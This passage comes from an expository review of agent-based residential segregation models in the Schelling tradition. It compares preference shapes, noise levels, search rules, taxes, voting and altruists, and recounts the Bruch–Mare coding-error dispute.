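The chessboard pattern broke down sooner than the striped one, even though everyone is better off in the chessboard. This is because agents can break up the chessboard through swaps that leave them no worse off, while the stripes break up only when agents make mistakes.

### How long it takes

A theorem about the long run is of little use if the process takes longer than any city lasts. Zhang therefore measured how long a 100 by 100 board took to go from random placement to a potential below 600.

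With β below 2, the runs never reached segregation. The waiting time dropped sharply as β rose past 2, and from β = 4 the runs always ended fairly quickly. Further increases shortened the wait by less and less, and beyond about 40 they made hardly any difference. The proof requires noise close to zero, but segregation appeared in the simulations with considerably more noise.

Zhang also compared neighbourhoods of four, eight and twelve agents, and found that agents separated most slowly in the smallest. Separation took less than half as long with eight neighbours as with four, and slightly less time with twelve than with eight. An agent with four neighbours can be in only five different situations, so many agents are in the same one, and the computer takes longer to draw two who could gain by trading. Each beneficial swap helps the pair more when neighbourhoods are small, but not enough to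 make up for the delay. The result partly reflects the way the computer pairs agents without regard to how much they want to move, whereas real people who are unhappy with their homes advertise and search.

These times are numbers of simulated swaps, which don't convert into years.

### When agents move alone into empty homes

Besides low noise and unlimited time, the proof assumes that there are no empty homes and that agents can pay each other to swap. Few people find a home by swapping with a stranger. Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2012), in *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, object that Zhang's agents can move only if two of them coordinate, whereas Schelling's moved by themselves. Zhang concedes other strong assumptions. There is no housing market, the two groups have mirror-image preferences, everyone within a group is identical, and contented agents get as many chances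 to move as discontented ones.

The proof doesn't carry over to agents who move alone. Grauwin and colleagues show that when agents move into empty homes and each has its own circle of neighbours, a potential function exists only if utility rises or falls in a straight line with the number of neighbours of each kind. If utility peaks in the middle, no such function exists, because a newcomer's effect on a neighbour depends on who else lives around that neighbour, which the newcomer's own gain doesn't reflect. *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2004) proves that the groups separate in a model with empty homes and rents that rise as an area fills up, but it assumes straight-line preferences, with white agents mildly preferring white neighbours and black agents caring only about the rent. In that model, the segregated city also has the highest total utility.

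For agents who like an even mix best and move alone, the evidence comes mostly from simulation. Grauwin and colleagues used a utility function of the same shape as Zhang's, with the even mix worth 1 and an all-like neighbourhood worth m. Their city had 900 homes, a few of them empty, and each agent took account of the 24 nearest homes. The noise matched Zhang's β = 10. The table gives the average share of like neighbours among the eight nearest homes, over 200 runs for each value:

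| Utility of all-like neighbours (m) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of like neighbours | 49% | 51% | 56% | 73% | 92% | 94% |

The groups separated here without swaps or payments, but only when an all-like neighbourhood was more than slightly better than an all-unlike one. The change came at roughly m = 0.25. Below that, the noise outweighs the majority side's small advantage. Zhang's condition that all-like must beat all-unlike by any amount is exact only as the noise approaches zero.

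Grauwin and colleagues proved the same condition for a city made up of separate blocks, where everyone in a block has the same neighbours. Agents in this model do move alone, and a potential function exists as long as almost no homes are empty. At very low noise, segregated blocks prevail over mixed ones exactly when m is above zero.

### Four preferences on a grid

Pancs and Vriend asked which feature of the preference does the work. In each period the computer picks one agent at random, and it makes a best response without any noise, choosing by lot if several places are equally good. Only the ranking of places matters, so they could compare a few simple shapes:

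- *Flat*: this is Schelling's threshold rule at 50 per cent.
- *Peak with a cut-off*: an even mix is best, and the agent likes a neighbourhood less the larger its own majority. Being in the minority is worthless.
- *Symmetric peak*: an even mix is best, and a majority is exactly as bad as a minority of the same size.
- *Spike*: only a perfectly even mix is worth anything.

The simulation placed ten agents of each kind on a 5 by 5 board with five empty squares, and ran 1,000 times for 100,000 periods under each preference. Separation was measured by counting clusters, which are groups of like agents connected horizontally or vertically, either directly or across empty squares that no agent of the other kind touches. Two clusters mean the two kinds are completely separated.

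| | Random placement | Flat | Peak with a cut-off | Symmetric peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of clusters | 7.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Average share of like neighbours | 47% | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| Agents (of 20) with no unlike neighbour | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 0.1 |

With the cut-off peak, 98 per cent of runs ended in complete separation, against 91 per cent for the flat preference, so agents who wanted mixture were no more likely to get it than agents who didn't care. Agents with the cut-off peak did have a slightly lower share of like neighbours, because they crowded along the border between the two groups, where mixed places remained. With the symmetric peak, the groups stayed largely mixed, and fewer agents were cut off from the other group than under random placement. The spike gave much the same results.

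The contrast was sharper on a 100 by 100 board with 4,000 agents of each kind. All runs started from the same random placement, with just over 2,000 clusters. After 50 million periods, about 4 clusters remained under the flat preference, 12 under the cut-off peak and around 1,700 under the symmetric peak.

On the small board, a preference for mixed neighbourhoods mostly ruled out equilibria that were not segregated. Of about 4.9 billion possible arrangements, 430,110 are equilibria under the flat preference and only 2,880 under the cut-off peak, and 64 per cent of those 2,880 are completely segregated. An agent with the flat preference will stay where its own group is a large majority even if a perfectly mixed home is empty, whereas an agent with the cut-off peak will move there. A mixed board usually has such a home for some agent, so mixed boards are probably the ones that fail to settle.

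Under both preferences that produced segregation, agents would rather live in their own group's ghetto than in the other group's. Evenly mixed places are scarce and soon taken, and each move disturbs the balance elsewhere. Before long, an agent can choose only between being heavily outnumbered and being in a large majority. An agent with the cut-off peak chooses the majority, while one with the symmetric peak has no preference between the two, so its moves don't add up to segregation.

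Pancs and Vriend got much the same pattern when they joined the edges of the board, when everyone moved at once, and when contented agents did not move. In their 2003 working paper, they conclude that best responses "will lead to segregation" even if everybody strictly prefers perfect integration. In the abstract of the 2007 journal article, they write "may lead" instead, which fits the symmetric peak better. They add that the result casts doubt on whether policies that promote openness and tolerance can produce integration.

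### Why a line is different

On Schelling's line, where agents move by squeezing in between two others, it doesn't matter whether they dislike being outnumbered more than being in the majority. Pancs and Vriend joined the ends of the line into a ring, with ten agents of each kind and four neighbours on either side of each agent. For each of the four preferences, all 1,000 runs ended in two solid blocks. They then proved that complete separation is the only long-run outcome on any ring with equal groups, provided each group has more members than an agent has neighbours on one side. The proof covers even agents who would rather be in any minority than in any majority, as long as they like an even mix best.

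This happens because an agent who squeezes in at the border between two blocks has four neighbours of one kind on its left and four of the other kind on its right, which is a perfect mix. The next agent to squeeze in there pushes the earlier arrival one place into its own block. Unlike on the grid, good places never run out, but nobody keeps one for long. At any moment, only four of the twenty agents, the ones at the two borders, have what they want. The others keep moving from the inside of a block to a border, and the blocks survive.

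So the blocks last even though they aren't an equilibrium when agents like an even mix best. The ring has 18 equilibria for such agents, including the one where the two kinds alternate, and in every one all agents have a perfect mix. The best-response runs never settled in any of them.

Larger rings take much longer to separate if the agents like mixing. With 100 agents of each kind, the flat preference produced complete separation within 25,000 periods, while agents with a peak or a spike were still in six blocks after 50 million. The ring sometimes became mixed again suddenly. In one run it had stayed at twelve blocks for almost 100,000 periods when the number of blocks jumped to 75, and later to 100, about what random placement would give. This can happen when a block shrinks to exactly four agents. An outsider who moves into the middle of it has two of them on each side and its own kind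 just beyond, so its neighbourhood is perfectly mixed. Its arrival also creates perfectly mixed places next to it, other agents move in, and the mixed stretch grows until it collapses again.

To test whether the difference came from using one dimension instead of two, Pancs and Vriend tried a row of 25 squares with its ends joined, ten agents of each kind and five empty squares. Agents could no longer squeeze in between others and had to move to an empty square, as on the checkerboard. Only the flat preference and the cut-off peak now led to segregation, just as they had on the grid. The symmetric agents had separated earlier because the rules let them push others aside.

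## How much do the agents lose, and what would prevent it?

When agents like an even mix best but still separate, another arrangement would make them all better off. Their loss is hard to calculate on a checkerboard, where each agent has a different set of neighbours. *Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) avoids this problem by dividing the city into separate blocks, so that everyone in a block has the same neighbours.

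### A city simple enough to solve on paper

All the agents are of one kind, and they care only about the density ρ of their block, which is the share of its homes that have someone living in them. Empty homes stand in for the other group, so a half-full block corresponds to an evenly mixed one. The utility has the same shape as in Zhang's model:

u(ρ) = 2ρ if ρ ≤ ½,

u(ρ) = m + 2(1 − m)(1 − ρ) if ρ > ½.

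A half-full block is worth 1, a full block is worth m, and a nearly empty one is worth almost nothing. At each step the computer picks an agent and an empty home in another block, and the agent is more likely to move the larger the value of

C = Δu + α(ΔU − Δu).

Δu is the change in the agent's own utility and ΔU is the change in the total utility of all agents, so the bracket is the externality. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it cares about its effect on others as much as its effect on itself. As before, there is a little noise. Half the homes are empty, so every agent would have a utility of 1 if they spread out evenly.

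### What selfish agents maximise

Grauwin and colleagues define a block's *link* as the total found by filling the empty block one agent at a time and adding up each agent's utility on arrival. In a large block, the link per home is the integral of the utility function, ℓ(ρ) = ∫₀^ρ u(r) dr.

When an agent moves, the list for its old block loses its last entry and the list for its new block gains one, so the link of the whole city changes by exactly the amount the mover gains. The link is therefore a potential function, like the number of unlike pairs in Zhang's model. If selfish agents rarely make moves that harm them, the city ends up in the arrangement with the highest link, which can be worked out by hand.

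Here is a block of ten homes with m = 0.5:

| Agents in the block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Link | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Total utility | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

Suppose a city has two such blocks and ten agents. With five agents in each block, the total utility is 10 and the link is 6.0. With all ten in one block, the total utility falls to 5 but the link rises to 6.5, so selfish agents end up crowded together. The link adds up the utility each agent had on arrival, leaving out any change caused by later arrivals.

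### The size of the loss

In a city with many large blocks, some blocks end up empty and the rest have whatever density gives the highest link per resident. For m = 0.5 and densities above one half, the link per resident is

ℓ(ρ)/ρ = 1.5 − 0.5ρ − 0.375/ρ,

which is highest at ρ = √0.75, or about 0.87. The utility there is 1.5 − 0.87 = 0.63, so the agents lose more than a third of what an even spread would give them. Grauwin and colleagues' simulated city had 36 blocks of 100 homes. Its 1,800 agents gathered in 20 blocks with an average density of 0.9 and left the other 16 empty. The formula predicts about 20.8 occupied blocks, and the link is almost the same for 20 as for 21.

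The same calculation for other values of m gives:

| Utility of a full block (m) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of occupied blocks | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility per agent | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |

The loss is greatest for the agents who most dislike crowding. They crowd even at m = 0, because the only alternative to a crowded block is an empty one, where a lone newcomer has almost no utility. (With two groups and hardly any empty homes, agents with m = 0 have no reason to separate, as in Zhang's model.)

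The loss is similar on a checkerboard. In *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, Grauwin and colleagues simulated agents from two groups, each of whom looked at the eight nearest homes. With m = 0.5, average utility settled at about 0.6, whereas a random board with every home occupied would give about 0.79. For m between 0.2 and 0.8, the agents ended up worse off than if they had been placed at random, even though nearly every move was meant to improve the mover's position.

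### How a block empties

The even spread is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by leaving a half-full block for another one. But it doesn't survive noise. In the city of two ten-home blocks with five agents each, suppose one agent moves across for some reason outside the model, and others follow:

| Move | Mover's utility before | Mover's utility after | Total utility of the city |
|---|---|---|---|
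| Start | | | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Only the first agent to move loses by moving, and it loses 0.1. Its move also makes the other nine lose 1.3 in total, mostly because the four agents left behind are now in a block that is too empty. The next mover neither gains nor loses, and the last three all gain. Grauwin and colleagues call this an avalanche, since each departure gives the remaining residents more reason to go.

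### How much regard for others is enough

If agents give some weight to their effect on others, the city settles where (1 − α) × link + α × total utility is highest. Grauwin and colleagues found that the even spread wins once α reaches the critical value

α_c = 1/(3 − 2m),

which is one half when m = 0.5.

You can derive the formula by following one avalanche in a large city, where the people leaving a half-full block scatter over many others. The first to leave gains nothing and the last gains almost 1, so the leavers gain ½ on average. They all start with a utility of 1 and end with about 1, so these gains only make up for what they lost as earlier leavers moved out. Each arrival also slightly crowds the residents of the new block, who lose a total of 1 − m. The avalanche stops being worthwhile once α(1 − m) reaches (1 − α)/2, which gives the critical value of α.

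This result surprised Grauwin and colleagues. Economists usually expect people to make the best choices for everyone only if they bear the full cost of the harm they do, which a Pigouvian tax would ensure. Here that means α = 1. In the block city, agents with α = 0.5 still undercount the harm they do, but not by enough for the city to settle into the crowded arrangement.

Even less regard helps. For m = 0.5, the same method gives these utilities:

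| Weight on others (α) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility per agent | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |

Agents who mind crowding less need a higher α to spread out. At m = 0.8, the occupied blocks are completely full, and nothing improves until α passes 0.2. An even spread requires α = 0.71.

### Charging for harmful moves

A government could get the same effect from selfish agents by charging each mover a fraction α of the harm the move does to others and rewarding any benefit. In checkerboard simulations by Grauwin and colleagues, charging one fifth of the harm was enough to reduce segregation and raise utility for m between 0.4 and 0.7.

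They contrast this with a remark by Pancs and Vriend, who thought that rewarding integrating moves or taxing segregating ones "might not work if it merely emulates the incentive structure" of the agents' preferences. The two claims are compatible because they concern different payments. A bonus for living in a mixed area raises the peak of the utility function. In Zhang's model the height of the peak has no effect on any swap, and in the block city a higher peak is like a lower m, which still leaves the agents crowded. The charge in the simulations depends on how a move affects other people, which isn't part of the mover's preference.

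The charge is hard to set because the authority has to know how every possible move would change the utility of everyone in both neighbourhoods.

Okada, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical cooperation model for mitigating the segregation phase in Schelling's model*, tested a charge that varied with how full each block was. People in sparse blocks already want to leave, and their leaving does little harm, so α can be low there. It needs to be high in blocks that are about half full, whose residents won't leave for an emptier block even when that would help others. In a city 30 per cent full, a uniform α had to reach 0.51 before average utility passed 0.9, while the varying charge needed an average α of only 0.12.

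The average tax rate is taken over all possible densities, from nearly empty to full, regardless of how many people live at each, so it doesn't show the rate residents would face. The rate is 1 in a half-full block and falls steeply on either side. In a run with an average of 0.1, people ended up in blocks about 63 per cent full, where the formula gives a rate close to zero. Okada and colleagues leave out the cost of running such a complicated tax.

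### Moving together

Agents in a crowded block could also escape without any charge if enough of them moved together. In the city where all ten agents live in one block, each has a utility of 0.5. An agent who moves alone to the empty block gets 0.2. If three move together, they get 0.6 each, but the seven who stayed get 0.8 each, so one of the three can gain by going back, and the others soon follow. If four move together, they get 0.8 each and none of them gains by returning. One of the six who stayed then gains by joining them, which gives everybody a utility of 1.

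Grauwin and colleagues tested a weaker kind of coordination that needs no central authority. Before an agent could move into an empty home, the four nearest residents voted on the move, each tending to vote for whatever raised their own utility. When the simulation started from a fully segregated checkerboard with m = 0.5, the voting broke up the two large segregated areas.

Voting undoes segregation, even though a vote can only block moves, because the voters like mixture too. A resident with seven neighbours from its own group and one empty home beside it would gain 0.125 from a newcomer of the other group and nothing from one of its own. Residents of uniform areas therefore welcome newcomers from the other group and are indifferent to those from their own, while residents of mixed areas vote against newcomers who would upset the balance. An agent that strays into the other group's area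 also votes to let in others like itself.

Voting has limits as a remedy. When each agent cared about the 44 nearest homes but only the four nearest residents voted, with almost no noise in their votes, the city formed stripes and average utility fell. The four voters acted in their own interest, and most of the people affected had no vote. The result also depends on what residents want. If they disliked mixture, they would vote to keep outsiders out.

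### A few altruists

*Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) used the block city with m = 0, an average density of 0.4 and no noise, and nobody had to arrange a group move. Most agents were egoists, who moved only if they gained by it, and a few were altruists, who moved only if total utility rose. Without altruists, the egoists crowded into blocks with a density of about 0.71 and had a utility of 0.59.

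Altruists leave crowded blocks, because their many former neighbours gain more than they themselves lose. They gather in a single sparse block. Once that block is about 30 per cent full, egoists prefer it to the crowded ones and start moving in. When it passes half full, the altruists leave and start again in another sparse block. Each round draws more egoists out of the crowded blocks, until everyone has a utility of 1.

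The share of altruists required is 1/(2ρ₀Q), where ρ₀ is the average density and Q the number of blocks. That is exactly enough to half-fill one block. In a city of 36 blocks with 225 homes each, that means about 113 altruists among 3,240 agents, or 3.5 per cent. A city with ten times as many blocks would also need about 113, or 0.35 per cent of its agents. Jensen and colleagues compare the altruists to a catalyst because they are never used up.

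Altruists don't always help. Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020), in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*, linked the blocks in a star, with one central block connected to all the others. Egoists alone could then reach the best arrangement, and adding altruists gradually lowered average utility. In a related model with two populations, *Hydrodynamics of Cooperation and Self-Interest in a Two-Population Occupation Model* (2024) reports that a tiny fraction of altruists has a very strong effect when noise is low, but leaves the effect at higher noise without a clear interpretation. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying their result directly to real cities, where people anticipate one another and disagree about what the best arrangement is.

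The altruists also have to know how each move affects the total. *Extending Schelling's segregation model from self orientation to social orientation* (Yu and Jin, 2025) tests a more ordinary kind of consideration. Its agents follow a 50 per cent threshold rule but also avoid upsetting their new neighbours when they move. This reduced segregation modestly, from 2.38 under Schelling's rule to 2.08 under the most considerate one, on an index where 0 means random placement. Segregation fell steadily as more agents adopted the rule, without the sudden change that altruists produced.

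The rule has a small effect partly because an agent can follow it and still add to the separation by moving in among its own kind, where it upsets nobody. Everyone ended up content with or without the new rules, so in this model there was no lost utility to recover.

### Refusing uniform neighbourhoods

The remaining remedy is to change what the agents want. In *Parable of the Polygons* (Vi Hart and Nicky Case, 2014), a playable essay, triangles and squares move to a random empty spot if fewer than a third of their neighbours are the same shape, and the board segregates as usual. If the reader then lowers the threshold to zero, the board stays segregated because no shape has a reason to move. But if the shapes also move when more than 90 per cent of their neighbours are the same shape, they mix.

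A shape with eight neighbours needs only one different neighbour to meet this demand. Yet agents who like an even mix best, and so seem to want far more diversity, stay segregated.

The outcomes differ because the agents feel differently about a uniform neighbourhood. An agent with an asymmetric preference stays in one because moving alone into the other group's neighbourhood would leave it worse off. A shape that refuses uniformity is already unhappy there, so it loses nothing by leaving. If it lands among the other shapes, it will probably move again, but while it is there it gives its neighbours the one different neighbour they wanted.

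Mixed boards also leave more shapes content than segregated ones. A shape with eight neighbours is content when three to seven of them are of its own kind. On a random board, 218 of the 256 possible patterns of neighbours meet this condition, or 85 per cent. On a 30 by 30 board divided into two solid bands, only the shapes in the four rows along the borders are content, or 13 per cent. Most shapes therefore stay put on a mixed board but keep moving on a segregated one.

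Hart and Case's result comes from a demonstration, without averages over many runs, but it agrees with Schelling's own experiment, in which an upper limit on like neighbours produced a mixed pattern after many more moves. It also fits Zhang's formula, where the gain from a swap depends on M, the advantage of all-like neighbours over all-unlike ones. M changes if agents dislike uniformity, but not if they only like mixture more.

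A charge could have the same effect without changing the agents' tastes. Suppose each agent in Zhang's model pays M for living entirely among its own group, less as the neighbourhood becomes more mixed, and nothing at an even mix. Being in the majority would then be exactly as bad as being in the minority, and the agents would no longer gain by separating. To set the charge, the authority would only need to know the mix around each home. But in a city that is already segregated, nearly everyone would pay at first, including people who would gladly live in a mixed area if they could find one.

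## Which assumptions decide whether segregation appears?

Hart and Case got their shapes to mix by changing the shapes' preferences. A modeller also has to decide how finely agents distinguish between neighbourhoods, how random their choices are, how far they look, how they search for a home and how large each group is. Many articles don't discuss these choices. In one well-known dispute, a conclusion about human preferences turned out to depend on the amount of randomness in the model and on an error in the code.

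### Do agents need a sharp threshold?

An agent with a 50 per cent threshold is equally dissatisfied whether 5 per cent or 45 per cent of its neighbours belong to its own group, but real people probably make finer distinctions. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, Bruch and Mare (2006) asked whether segregation still appears when agents respond to every small difference.

Their city was a 500 by 500 board with 15 per cent of its homes empty and equal numbers of black and white agents, spread perfectly evenly at the start. At each step the computer drew one agent, who compared its own home with every empty one and took account of the 24 homes around each. The agent then chose home *j* with probability

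P(j) = e^(βF(xⱼ)) / Σₖ e^(βF(xₖ)),

where *x* is the share of like neighbours, *F* is the utility of that share, and the sum runs over all the homes the agent could choose. As in Zhang's model, which uses the same formula for two options, a high β means little noise. Threshold agents have the usual utility of 0 or 1, with the threshold at ½. In the smooth version F(x) = x, so every extra like neighbour makes a home a little better.

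With β = 1, the threshold agents segregated but the smooth agents hardly did, with a dissimilarity index that levelled off at about 0.1. Bruch and Mare reported that raising β as far as 55 made no difference to the smooth agents. They concluded that high segregation occurs only when people follow thresholds, and that racial preferences alone may not account for the segregation of American cities.

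They explained the result by a "cascade toward integration". Suppose a white agent moves by chance into an area with hardly any white residents. If agents respond smoothly to an area's racial mix, the area becomes slightly more attractive to other white agents and slightly less attractive to black agents, so another white agent is a little more likely to follow. Under the threshold rule, an area that goes from 4 to 8 per cent white remains unsatisfactory to white agents, so the first move does not make another more likely.

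The cascade does occur, but van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce the claim that it happens at every β. They had different programmers write the model in two programming languages, and the two versions agreed with each other but not with the published results. After a million steps, raising β from 1 to 55 increased the dissimilarity index by 0.53 for smooth agents and by 0.25 for threshold agents. Smooth and threshold agents differed by only 0.11 at β = 1 and 0.17 at β = 55, and at β = 55 the smooth agents were more segregated. Of the values they tried, β = 1 was the only one at which threshold agents segregated and smooth agents mixed.

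Choices are noisy at β = 1. If half of the empty homes are satisfactory, a threshold agent still picks an unsatisfactory one 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.7 per cent at β = 5.

### The turning point at β = 2

A much smaller model shows why noise matters so much. Bruch and Mare described a city with two neighbourhoods and equal groups, and van de Rijt and colleagues solved it. Let *m* be the share of white agents who live in neighbourhood 1. The same share of black agents live in neighbourhood 2, so *m* is also the white share of neighbourhood 1. At each step everyone chooses again, and for smooth agents

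m(next) = e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1−m))).

Starting from complete separation (m = 1) with β = 1, the share falls to 0.73, then 0.61, then 0.56, and approaches an even mix. With β = 3, it falls to 0.95, then 0.94, and settles at 0.93.

The turning point comes from what happens close to an even mix. If m = ½ + d, where d is a small imbalance, the formula gives approximately

m(next) = ½ + (β/2)d.

The imbalance halves at every step when β = 1, stays the same size when β = 2, and grows by half at every step when β = 3. So smooth preferences segregate the city only when people respond to a small imbalance strongly enough to produce a larger one.

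Threshold agents don't need a large β, because they respond to any imbalance as if it were complete. If neighbourhood 1 is 55 per cent white and neighbourhood 2 is 45 per cent white, white threshold agents at β = 1 choose neighbourhood 1 73 per cent of the time. Smooth agents choose it 52 per cent of the time, which is less than the 55 per cent they started from. The formula gives these long-run values for a city that starts out separated:

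| β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each group in its main neighbourhood, smooth | 50% | 50% | 50% | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| The same, threshold | 50% | 73% | 88% | 92% | 95% | 99% |

Thresholds therefore help segregation to withstand noise, but with little noise it appears without them.

### How the dispute ended

Mare eventually acknowledged the error to van de Rijt and colleagues and showed them corrected results for β from 1 to 5, which matched theirs. Another error had understated segregation in the runs based on preferences estimated from a Detroit survey. In their published reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare wrote that they had found the mistake while preparing their code for release. They withdrew the claim about higher values of β and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation.

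Because of the error, the 2006 article also reported that steep smooth preferences could segregate a 10 by 10 board but not a 500 by 500 one. Its appendix explained the difference by arguing that one person's move matters less in a large city. In the corrected runs, the large board segregates too.

Bruch and Mare still maintain that the form of the preference matters, and they are partly right. When they ran the model for many more steps at β = 55, the smooth agents reached their highest segregation after about three million steps, while the threshold agents were still separating and slowly closing the gap. The smooth agents were therefore more segregated after one million steps because they separated faster. A smooth agent whose neighbours are 60 per cent like itself would rather have 80 per cent, so nearly all smooth agents add to the separation. A threshold agent is content with any majority,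 so only outnumbered agents add to it, and there are fewer and fewer of them.

The relevant range of β depends on how strongly people care about their neighbours' colour. By Bruch and Mare's own survey estimates, people care much more than β = 1 implies. In the function Bruch and Mare fitted to the answers of white respondents in Los Angeles and Boston, going from no same-colour neighbours to only same-colour neighbours raises the exponent by about 11.5, compared with 1 in the smooth model at β = 1.

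What the noise represents also matters. Bruch and Mare use it to represent everything the model leaves out, such as clean air or a nearby beach, and differences in how much people value these things. Van de Rijt and colleagues object that such advantages last. Someone who accepts an unwelcome mix of neighbours because the schools are good will still like the schools next year, but a simulated agent draws a new random value every time it chooses and soon leaves. They argue that the modelled noise is more like throwing darts at a map. A model with lasting attractions might therefore behave differently from either side's simulations.

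Bruch and Mare add that smooth preferences can lead to mixing only if people can reverse their choices, a condition that applies beyond housing. In a model of first marriage, the pressure to marry grows smoothly with the share of one's contemporaries who are already married. But nobody can return to never having married, so every chance event raises that share until the whole group is married.

### Noise can mix people who would rather separate

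At β = 1 the smooth agents all prefer their own group, yet they live in mixed areas. Each has a utility of about ½ and would have 1 if the groups separated. This outcome is wasteful in the sense used for the party, but here the arrangement nobody wanted is integration.

Van de Rijt and colleagues then gave the agents a preference for mixed neighbourhoods. An agent's utility rose in a straight line from 0 with no like neighbours to 1 with an even mix, then fell in a straight line to ¼ with only like neighbours, the same shape as Zhang's utility function. These agents segregated once β was high enough. In a second version, utility was 1 for any share of like neighbours from 25 to 75 per cent and unchanged at the extremes, and the agents stayed mixed.

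The first version does not stay mixed because agents respond to small differences between mixed neighbourhoods. A home with 45 per cent like neighbours is worth 0.9 and one with 55 per cent is worth 0.925. At β = 55, an agent choosing between the two takes the second about 80 per cent of the time, and these choices slowly build up majorities. In the second version both homes are worth 1, so agents have no reason to prefer either one.

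Van de Rijt and colleagues describe a paradox of strong and weak preferences, in which weak preferences can mix people who want to be separate and strong ones can separate people who want to mix. Bruch and Mare attribute the apparent paradox to a utility function with an unrealistically sharp peak. They gave all their agents the preferences that black respondents had expressed in Detroit in 1992, which varied little over a wide range of mixed neighbourhoods. The resulting dissimilarity index was about 0.1, which indicates little segregation. They leave open how wide the range of almost equally preferred neighbourhoods must be to prevent segregation.

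The flat top may be only part of the explanation. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that segregation collapsed when they lowered the value of all-like neighbours from ¼ towards 0, and in the simulations by Grauwin and colleagues the change also came at about ¼. In the function that Bruch and Mare fitted to the 1976 answers of black respondents in Detroit, moving from no like neighbours to only like ones adds about 18 per cent as much value as moving from none to the best mix. If the 1992 answers were similar, these agents would gain too little from being in a majority to outweigh the noise.

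### Fifty-four ways to move house

All the agents in that dispute could inspect every empty home in the city, unlike Schelling's agents or NetLogo's. To find out how much such details matter, Boke and colleagues varied four things:

- Agents look at the nearest empty homes, at random ones, or at random ones with closer homes more likely.
- They accept any empty home, one that is better than their present home, or only a satisfactory one.
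- They can inspect one home before giving up, a large number, or as many as it takes.
- Two agents either can or cannot occupy the same place.

This gives 54 combinations. For each one, Boke and colleagues ran the model on a 100 by 100 board at many thresholds and densities, and counted the abrupt changes as the threshold rose:

| Abrupt changes | What happens as the threshold rises | Rule sets |
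|---|---|---|
| None | The board stays mixed throughout | 10 |
| One | The board goes from mixed to segregated | 14 |
| Two | The board goes from mixed to segregated and back to mixed | 20 |
| Depends on how far agents search | Any of the above | 10 |

The classes stayed the same under other measures of segregation, such as the number of clusters or the length of the border between the groups.

Whether the second change occurs depends on what agents will accept. It results from the failures at high thresholds described earlier, and it normally disappears if agents accept any improvement.

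The first change depends on how agents search for a new home. With half of the board occupied, it came at a threshold of about 35 per cent when agents searched at random and 45 per cent when they tried the nearest homes first. An agent that moves to the nearest empty home keeps most of its old neighbours, because each agent in these runs took account of everyone within ten squares. That area holds up to 316 places, and a move of one square replaces only 21 of them. The mover therefore gains little, and the disturbance stays local. If agents take the nearest empty home without checking that it suits them, the two changes meet at about 50 per cent and segregation never appears.

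Only the 14 rule sets with one change behave as most people imagine Schelling's model does. Boke and colleagues warn that many important articles use rules from other classes, so researchers cannot simply combine the articles' results. Their classification covers equal groups on a square board with a threshold rule. They have not yet analyzed other utility functions in the same way.

### How far agents look

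Schelling's own rules combine nearest search with a neighbourhood of the eight surrounding squares, and under these rules Boke and colleagues found the first change at about 30 per cent. The figure is lower because the neighbourhood is smaller. On a random board, the share of like neighbours varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n for *n* neighbours, which is 18 percentage points for eight neighbours and 4 points for 150. An agent with eight neighbours and a threshold of 35 per cent is often discontent, because its share only has to fall about one standard deviation below average. With 150 neighbours, the share would have to fall nearly four standard deviations below average, so almost no agent starts a chain of moves. Each move also changes the share less when agents have many neighbours.

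Segregation is harder to start when agents consider a wider neighbourhood, but when it does start, the single-group areas are larger. Benenson and Hatna's *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics* cites simulations by Laurie and Jaggi in which wider neighbourhoods produced fewer and larger patches.

For a ring with a threshold of one half, Brandt and her colleagues proved in 2012 that the average length of the final segregated blocks grows no faster than the square of *w*, the number of places an agent looks to each side. Blocks much longer than that are exponentially rare. If agents look twice as far, this limit on the average length quadruples.

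Barmpalias and his colleagues proved that, in the range below one half where the ring still segregates, the typical block length grows exponentially with *w*. With a wide view, the starting points are so rare that each block can spread very far before it meets another. These theorems concern large values of *w*, so we can learn little from them about a line where each person looks at only four neighbours on either side.

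### Moves by people who have no complaint

In Schelling's model, agents with enough similar neighbours are satisfied and never move. Real people also move for a new job, a larger flat or a marriage. Benenson and Hatna therefore let a satisfied agent consider moving on 1 turn in 100, but only to a home that would also satisfy it.

This kind of random movement lowers the threshold at which segregation starts. With 24 neighbours to consider, a random board starts to segregate at a threshold of about one fifth, compared with about one third if content agents stay put. Random moves gradually rearrange a board that would otherwise have settled, and sometimes create a cluster large enough to attract other agents. But more frequent moves also break up new clusters, and the threshold is about 26 per cent when content agents try to move on every turn.

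Random moves between equally satisfactory homes help the board reach segregated arrangements, but random moves into worse homes, which are frequent when β is low, keep undoing them.

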